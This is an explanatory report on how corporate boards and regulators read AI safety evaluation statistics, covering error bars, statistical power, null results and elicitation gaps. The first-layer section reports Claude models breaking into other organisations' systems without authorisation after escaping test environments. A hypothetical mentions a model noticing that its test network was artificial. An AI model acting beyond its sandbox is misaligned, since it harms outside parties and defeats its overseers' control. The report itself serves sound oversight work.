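# Can corporate boards and regulators interpret the statistics in AI safety evaluations?

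## Who has to read AI safety evaluations, and what do they decide?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a pathogen. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models run these tests before and after release, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Many of the chief executives, company directors, auditors and officials who make or review those decisions have never run such a test. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that outside auditors and a committee of each company's board should oversee how they control the risks. That oversight depends heavily on whether the auditors and directors can judge the statistics they are given.

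President Donald Trump signed the two-page Accord with an executive from each company: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA. The "super intelligence" in its title means AI in general. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

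### The four layers

The Accord sets out four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. In the first layer, a company's own staff monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models" during training and deployment. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend. The staff watch for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino noted that Anthropic had recently reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, after the models reached the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

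The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" and whether staff fix the problems they find. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all the others and makes sure the company addresses their findings.

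An auditor can confirm that controls are "operating as intended" by checking that the company ran every test in its plan, logged the results and escalated the alarming ones, without asking whether the plan included enough trials to detect the danger. The second and third layers check these controls but not the inferences drawn from the results. If nobody lower down examines those inferences, the job falls to the board committee, whose members are the furthest from the data.

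The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its signatories acknowledged that it might one day make sense to write the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

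The commitment is also loosely worded. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the signatories had not defined who is qualified to carry out the independent assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. There is a similar gap in the requirements for the board committee. The wording quoted by Free Press Journal requires the committee to be independent but does not require any member to have worked with experimental data.

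### Evaluations, thresholds and system cards

Companies were testing their models long before the Accord. Two years earlier, a group of them committed in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". Many then published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies and finds several shared elements, including evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and some intention to set up internal and external oversight.

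Most such policies centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or hold back release. A threshold might be that a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Evaluations supply the evidence on whether a model has reached it. The company then reports its conclusion, with some of the evidence, in a system card, the report it publishes with a model.

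A threshold of that sort is written in words, but an evaluation produces a number, so somebody has to decide what number would meet the threshold. METR found that the policies of xAI and of Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, and that most others do not. At most companies, then, staff use their judgement to decide whether a model's success rate puts it below the threshold, and a more senior reader who wants to check their conclusion needs to see how they reached it.

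### How one result travels upward

A hypothetical example shows what can happen to a result before it reaches a board or regulator. Suppose a testing team builds ten simulated company networks and lets a new model attack each of them ten times. The model breaks in on three of the hundred attempts, all on the same network, so its success rate is three in ten there and zero on the other nine. The team also knows that an engineer finished better hacking tools for the model two days before the deadline, which left time to try them on only two networks, and that in several transcripts the model remarked that the network looked artificial.

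The team's write-up goes first to the company's safety staff. At OpenAI this is the internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Such a group has to review results on biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and other risks before a launch, so it needs short answers. Even an honest summary with no mistakes can leave out important details. The team's result becomes "3% success on network attacks; below threshold". The average is correct, but it hides the one network where the model did well, which may be the one most like a real target. The late tools and the transcripts appear only in an appendix, if at all.

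The next reader is the chief executive. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated person makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explained in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The chief executive mostly needs a recommendation, and weighs it against a launch date and competitors' plans. That recommendation can omit the 3% altogether and give only a category (below threshold) and a proposed set of safeguards. The category has no margin of error, and it doesn't distinguish a model just below the threshold from one far below it.

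The board committee hears about the decision from the people who made it. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee as an independent body in September 2024, it announced that the committee would "be briefed by company leadership on safety evaluations for major model releases" (*Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, a repost of a Verge report). Such a briefing tends to include the conclusion and the reasons for it but omit disagreement. An engineer who wanted another week with the new tools is not in the room, and the directors have no way of knowing about the objection. The Accord could help, because under its fourth layer the committee also gets reports directly from the internal checking team and from the outside evaluators, some of whom now work inside the companies. Directors could then at least compare different accounts of the same test.

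Government officials are the last to read the results. They can read the system card, which the company has shortened and stripped of trade secrets and anything that might help an attacker, and they may get more in private. In the United States, the terms of that private access are unclear. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), AI policy advocates urged the President to publish the voluntary framework behind an executive order of 2 June, under which the federal government reviews frontier models in confidence. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers ask how many trials are behind a result or accept the same "below threshold" that the directors saw.

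In this example, each summary leaves out reasons for doubt before it leaves out the finding, because the next reader asked for the finding. By the time the result reaches the people with the most authority to stop a release, it looks more certain than it did to the people who produced it.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI has the clearest formal arrangement of the companies that signed. Its business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit. Stokel-Walker reported that a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, part of the company's restructuring in October 2025, gave the committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures. The committee can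 also halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. To use that power well, its members would have to find weaknesses in results that the company's staff had accepted.

The Decoder listed four members when the committee launched as an independent body in 2024. They were the chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly general counsel of Sony. Kolter, the only machine-learning researcher of the four, can presumably analyze a benchmark without help. The committee's ability to do so depends on how much the others defer to him and whether he has time to examine the evidence behind the briefing.

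Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, which is meant to keep the chair at some distance from the company's commercial interests. Many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the restructuring gave stronger protection than earlier proposals, but worried that directors who serve on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as a director. He is also a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

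In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees and investors revolted, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, so the episode doesn't show how a board would fare if it blocked a dangerous model. It does show that directors may struggle to uphold a decision that staff and investors oppose, even when they have the formal power to make it. A committee that halted a profitable release because of a disputed statistic would probably face similar opposition.

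Power is more dispersed at Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its share offering in November, describes two bodies with special voting rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The board has seven seats, of which the trust fills four and the founders control the vote on three.

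Neither body decides on releases. The trustees can replace directors, but that is a slow way to stop a launch planned for next week. The board could presumably forbid a release, since Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives a board direction of the company's business. It is unclear, though, whether anyone has to consult the board before a release. Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

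The trust's directors also fell short of a majority shortly before the offering. The Tech Policy Press article *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* reports that trust-appointed directors make up a majority of the board, but one of the trust's four seats was empty on 7 October, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three trust-appointed directors (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investors' choice, Yasmin Razavi). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the casting vote in a tie.

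Of these six, Dario Amodei has the research background. He trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. He is also the executive whose decisions the board exists to oversee. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was once chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Razavi is a venture capitalist. Narasimhan is a physician who has run the drug company Novartis, whose business depends on the results of clinical trials. None of the trust's three choices made a career in AI research.

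Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and says the founders and employees together can overrule it. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since trustees may know a lot about AI risk even if their job is mainly to choose directors. A trust like that affects how evaluations are read mostly through the directors it picks.

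How Google decides is much less clear from public accounts. Pichai's signature commits the company to having an independent board committee that receives reports on its controls, but does not settle whether the committee could hold back a model. Under the fourth layer, as reported, directors are to oversee, receive reports and ensure that the company fixes identified problems. These duties do not include a power to halt a release. OpenAI's committee has that power because of the agreement with California, which predates the Accord by almost a year.

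### Calculating, judging and asking

Whether people like these can interpret the statistics depends on which of three tasks they have to do. The first is calculation, such as working out the success rate from three successes in a hundred attempts, and how far it might be from the true rate. The testing team should do this, and it matters little if a director can't, as long as the report gives the answer.

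Judging whether the statistic supports the claim is harder, and no formula can settle it. In the invented case, the claim is that the model cannot break into a well-defended network without help. Three successes in a hundred may be good evidence if the ten networks resemble real ones and the testers drew out the model's full ability. The same figure is weak evidence if the nine networks the model failed to break into were unrealistically hard, or if the late tools would have doubled the score. This judgement requires an understanding of both the statistics and the attack, and few people outside the testing team and the safety staff have both.

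The third task, knowing what to ask, falls most naturally to a board committee or a regulator. How many different networks were there, and on which did the model succeed? What did the team try last, and did the score go up? Does anyone who worked on the test disagree with the summary? What result would have led the staff to recommend against release, and did they write it down beforehand? A retired general or a former general counsel can ask these questions without computing anything, but they have to know to ask them and recognise an answer that avoids them. OpenAI's committee needs this skill more than most, because it can halt a model even when the calculation shows that the model has met the thresholds.

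## What can a test score show, and how certain is it?

A success rate from a safety evaluation is an estimate, based on a sample of attempts, of how often a model would succeed across all the attempts the testers could have made. Repeating the test would give a slightly different score, because a language model's output is partly random and because the testers could have picked other tasks. Directors need to recognise a few statistical terms that express how far the score might be from the true rate.

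### From a score to a range

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 20% of attempts at a certain attack. Testers make 100 attempts, and the model succeeds in 14. The sample size, or number of independent trials, is 100. The observed rate of 14% is below the threshold, but the model's true success rate could still be 20% or higher.

The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the true rate over many repeats of the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an introduction to these methods from Anthropic, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p in n trials. For a score of 14% in 100 trials, it is √(0.14 × 0.86/100), or about 3.5 percentage points. Roughly 95% of repeated scores would land within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score, here 7.2% to 20.8%, is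 called a 95% confidence interval. If the test were repeated many times, roughly 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate.

The simple method makes the range too narrow when the test is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests and found that, with 100 questions, these "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model never succeeds, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, as if the testers had proved the attack impossible. The Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend, avoids this by, roughly, adding two successes and two failures to the results. For 14 successes in 100, it runs from about 8.5% to 22.1%.

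The test has therefore not established that the model is below the threshold. The true rate could be 10%, which is well below the company's threshold, or 21%, which is above it. More trials would narrow the interval, but its width shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many trials. With 56 successes in 400 attempts, the score would still be 14%, but the interval would run from 10.9% to 17.7%, and the company could fairly say that the model is below the threshold.

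Charts can make the first result look like the second. Many AI developers draw error bars that extend one standard error either side of the score. For 14 successes in 100, such a bar runs from 10.5% to 17.5%, entirely below the 20% line. Arawjo (2026) writes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that these bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, yet viewers treat them as nearly certain. He found that Google DeepMind had reported standard errors, that Anthropic had published bars without making clear what they showed, and that METR was the only organisation he came across that used 95% intervals. Readers can turn a one-standard-error bar into an approximate 95% interval by doubling its length.

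### Comparing two models

Companies also compare a new model with its predecessor. Suppose the old model succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts and the new one in 18. The standard error of the difference combines the standard errors of the two scores and is √(3.2² + 3.8²), or about 5 points. The difference is 6 points, give or take about 10, so the new model might be anywhere from 4 points less capable to 16 points more.

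A test like this has low statistical power, which is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. If the true rates were 12% and 18%, two sets of 100 trials would produce an interval that excludes zero only about 22% of the time. To reach 80%, the conventional target, the team would need about 550 trials per model. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a study as underpowered if its interval includes both zero and the smallest difference that would matter, which readers can check without calculation. A finding of "no significant increase" from such a study gives the board almost no information about whether the rate increased.

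The team can reduce the margin of error without running more trials by giving both models identical tasks and comparing their scores task by task. Much of the random variation then cancels out, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin in this example falls from 10 points to 7 under Miller's formula for paired results, which is still too wide for a firm conclusion.

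It is also a mistake to compare the two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. Arawjo notes that when two 95% intervals only just touch, a difference that large would arise by chance alone less than 1% of the time. Intervals can therefore overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so it is better to ask for the interval on the difference itself.

### Showing that an ability is absent

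One successful attack is enough to show that a model can carry it out. It is harder to show that a model can't, or that it succeeds too rarely to matter. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat this as a one-sided test. The testers assume that the true success rate is at or above the threshold, and reject that assumption only if it would make a score as low as the observed one very unlikely. With a threshold of 20%, 100 trials and the usual 5% limit on error, they can reject it only if the model succeeds 13 times or fewer, so the model with 14 successes narrowly fails the test. This requirement is slightly easier to meet than the 95% interval, because it guards against error in one direction only.

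A safe model can also fail such a test. One with a true rate of 10% would pass about 88% of the time, but one with a true rate of 14% would pass less than half the time. A company whose safe model fails has good reason to run more trials, but it can't continue until the score looks acceptable, because chance will sometimes produce a passing score. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a sequential test that deals with this problem. The team sets two limits in advance, checks the evidence as trials accumulate, and stops when the evidence crosses either limit. When the ability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. They also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that an ability was absent were underpowered for the policy claims they accompanied.

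The chance of an error grows with the number of abilities a company tests. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold on 20 unrelated abilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. The chance of at least one false clearance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each test may have only a 0.25% chance of wrongly clearing the model. The Simes correction, which ranks the results before comparing them with a series of limits, is less strict. A company that releases a model only if all 20 tests clear it needs no correction for that decision, because any single dangerous ability still has only a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared. The correction matters when a system card contains 20 separate claims and readers rely on each of them.

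### What zero harms can rule out

The most reassuring outcome is a null result, in which the testers never observe the harmful behaviour. Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the chance of n safe responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest plausible rate, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 520 requests, the exact formula gives 0.57%, or one harmful response in 174.

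A model can be well under that limit and still do a lot of harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a model giving a harmful response to one such request in 1,000 would get through all 520 without a failure 59% of the time (0.999⁵²⁰). Over a million such requests, it would give about 1,000 harmful responses.

The limit is much weaker for any one kind of harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients as well as to whole trials. If the 520 requests covered ten kinds of harm equally, each kind would have only 52 requests, and its limit would be about 6%. "No harmful responses in 520 requests" would be true, but a director worried about biological weapons could conclude only that the failure rate there is probably below 6%.

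When no adverse events are recorded in a medical trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients or test runs. In an AI evaluation, thoroughness depends largely on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what the model can do.

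### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result with a likelihood ratio: the chance of that result if the model is dangerous, divided by its chance if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. She defines a dangerous model as one with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable model as one with half that rate. For 520 clean trials, the ratio is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. A director who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 44%.

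The same clean run is far more informative about a common harm. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 200, the ratio falls to about 0.07 and the director's estimate drops from 50% to 7%. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would produce about five harmful responses in 520 trials, so seeing none would be unlikely. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the testers would probably see none or one.

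Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials needed for each strength of claim. Each column in Kaur's table compares the harm rate in its heading with half that rate.

| What a clean result would achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the odds towards safety twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
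| Shifts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shifts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Choosing a row requires judging how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is a suitable question for a board or regulator. If they think releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and initially consider the model equally likely to be dangerous or safe, they need the bottom row. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for a harm rate of 1 in 100 but far too few for 1 in 10,000. She concludes that test sets are useful for common harms, but that for sufficiently rare ones developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger sets. She assumes the harm rates, and few researchers have measured the real ones, but the difference between the first and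 third columns is too large for that to change the conclusion.

She calculates that, for harms more common than about 1 in 750, a clean run of 520 trials is stronger evidence than a run with a single harmful response. For example, a dangerous model that failed 1 in 100 times would fail about five times in 520 trials, so both results point towards the safer hypothesis, and the clean run does so more strongly. But if a single occurrence would be catastrophic, the failure still matters more, because it shows that the model can produce the harm.

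The number of prompts a test needs also depends on its purpose. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, its harm rate is probably below 1%. But if a company runs the same 520 prompts on a new model and its predecessor, it has only a 23% chance of detecting that the harm rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. For an 80% chance, it would need 3,679 prompts per model.

A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide as much evidence as a larger test. Kaur imagines a team of expert attackers whose campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then one ninth as likely with a dangerous model as with an acceptable one (a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9). That is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would give about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable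 models, its failure would be much weaker evidence. To check the 90% figure, the team needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. The campaign counts as a single trial however many prompts the attackers send, because they choose each prompt based on the last reply.

### Related prompts

All the formulas so far assume independent trials, but test prompts often come in families, with many rewordings of the same request, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the rest. The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. To estimate it, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (completely). With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor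 is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

In the invented test of ten computer networks, the model broke in on three of 100 attempts, all on the same network. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 1.0% to 8.5%. But the successes cluster so strongly that ρ is about 0.22 and the divisor is 3, so the 100 attempts give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The top of the interval rises to roughly 15%. That figure is approximate because ten networks are too few to estimate ρ well and because, as Kaur warns, putting an effective sample size into the ordinary formulas is only a rough guide. On the one network where the model succeeded, its three successes in ten attempts are compatible with any true rate from 11% to 60%.

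Clustering can greatly increase the standard error in real tests. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the standard error was 3.05 times as large once he allowed for questions that shared a passage. The score was therefore only about as precise as one from a ninth as many independent questions.

### The test's own questions and questions like them

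A score can describe how a model does on a particular set of questions, or how it would do on all questions of that kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The two estimates may be almost the same number, but the second has a wider confidence interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. NIST's online summary, *New Report*, illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Two models can differ significantly on those questions even though the data don't show that they would differ on science questions in general.

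Safety thresholds nearly always concern the wider group of tasks, not just the ones in the test. If testers built ten simulated networks and ran a model on each one 1,000 times, they would learn almost exactly how well it breaks into those ten, but very little about how it would do on an eleventh. Miller calculates that if a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking six times reduces it by five ninths. Repetition alone can't reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires new questions.

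Keller and colleagues propose a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each AI system. It often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on both puzzles about simple tables and puzzles about logical fallacies. The averages alone would not show that the models were more consistent on each table puzzle than on each fallacy puzzle, but that their results varied more from one table puzzle to the next.

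Neither kind of accuracy helps if the testers chose the wrong type of question. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages from users of AI chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is limited evidence of a problem, because a test of attacks should look different from everyday use. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

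### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate usually refers to a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also reports success over repeated tries. The Google team wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four similar versions, and asked each of 18 models every question six times. They then estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, at least once in 16 tries across a family, and on all 16.

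| Model | Single try | At least once in 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The models' scores differ by less than seven points on a single try, but by 29 points when a model must get all 16 tries right. A reader can't calculate the last column from the first. If each try had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It does better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores do not describe performance on everyday questions.

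Which of these measures matters for safety depends on whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed. An attacker who can try again needs only one success, so a model with a true success rate of 30% against one network has a 97% chance of breaking in at least once in ten independent attempts. A safeguard has to work every time, and one that blocks 99% of harmful requests has only a 37% chance of blocking 100 in a row, again assuming independence.

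Safety tests that ask each question once can miss that a model may respond differently when asked again. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the setting that controls how random the answers are. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got verdicts (refused, partly answered or fully answered) that varied between runs. For one model, a single run matched the result of many runs 92.5% of the time. Frontier models may be more consistent, and some of the changes in verdict came from the AI model that marked the answers.

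### When another model marks the answers

Many evaluations use an AI model as a judge, since people can't read tens of thousands of responses, and the judge's mistakes affect the statistics. Suppose the judge recognises only 80% of harmful responses. If it flags none in 520, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of flagged responses at 3/520, or 0.58%, but the limit on the rate of harmful responses is 3/(520 × 0.8), or 0.72%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a test of whether a failure rate is below a threshold. The test allows for both missed harms and false alarms by the judge.

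Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows that close agreement with human markers, the usual defence of an AI judge, is not enough. In his simulations, statistical tests run directly on a judge's scores too often found differences that did not exist, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement looked almost perfect. Small, consistent biases can remain even when agreement is high, and they can look like real effects. He recommends having people mark a sample of the responses, using their marks to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the result.

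Running the same test again with the same judge won't expose such a bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) advises readers to treat an interval based only on reruns as the minimum uncertainty, because it leaves out disagreement between judges and the effect of rewording prompts. For the evaluations it examined that used AI judges, it projected that averaging several judges' verdicts would reduce the variance more than any other single change.

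## What is an elicitation gap, and can a reader of the report see it?

Elicitation is how testers bring out a model's abilities, by writing prompts, supplying tools, setting the computing budget and sometimes training the model further. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in a test and what it could do with better elicitation. Standard errors and effective sample sizes describe the uncertainty in the test that a team ran. They do not measure the elicitation gap, which can be much larger than that uncertainty. A reader can judge the gap only from a description of how the testers worked.

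### What testers can change

The easiest change is to the prompt, since clearer instructions or a few worked examples can turn a failure into a success. Testers can also change the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands, see the results and plan its next step. They can allow more attempts and tell the model whether each one worked. They can raise the computing budget, usually measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A long hacking task can use tens of millions of tokens. If testers have access to the model itself, they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task or training it not to refuse.

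Early estimates of the gap were large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a security benchmark test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of software flaw). With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites a 2025 estimate by Pimpale and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with more. Both models are long out of date, but testers have measured large gaps in newer ones too.

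### What the confidence interval leaves out

At the company with the 20% threshold, the model scored 14% in 400 attempts, with an interval of 10.9% to 17.7%. Suppose the testers stopped each attempt at 2 million tokens, and a second team repeats the test with 20 million tokens per attempt. This time the model succeeds in 120 of 400 attempts, or 30%, with an interval of 25.7% to 34.7%.

The two intervals don't overlap, yet neither team made a statistical mistake. The first interval reflects chance variation in scores with a budget of 2 million tokens. If the first team had made 40,000 attempts at that budget, its interval would have shrunk to between 13.7% and 14.3%. The result would have looked more convincing but been just as far from 30%. A director who asked only for the sample size and the interval would have had no reason to doubt it.

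### How much the budget matters

The most detailed measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit answers repeatedly. In half of the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget exceeded what published tests usually allow.

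| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

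The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. But on the medical questions, a 600-fold increase made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra budget helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an attack.

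Hacking fits that description well. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests it ran with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which almost any attacker could afford. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a model that scored 14% would pass a 20% threshold after little more than one doubling.

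AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Capability thresholds are often about these tasks. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models on its hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend across models released over the past year about 60% steeper. An official who relied on results from the lower limit would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

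More spending doesn't always help, even in computer security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success rose with the budget on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but didn't meaningfully improve on a benchmark of defensive work.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that unequal budgets can also distort comparisons with people. In OpenAI's PaperBench, which asks AI agents to reproduce machine-learning papers, researchers with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The difference in time was perhaps reasonable in April 2025, when models' results stopped improving after a few hours of work. A report that a newer model is "below expert level" would need to state how much time and money each side had.

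### How much the tools matter

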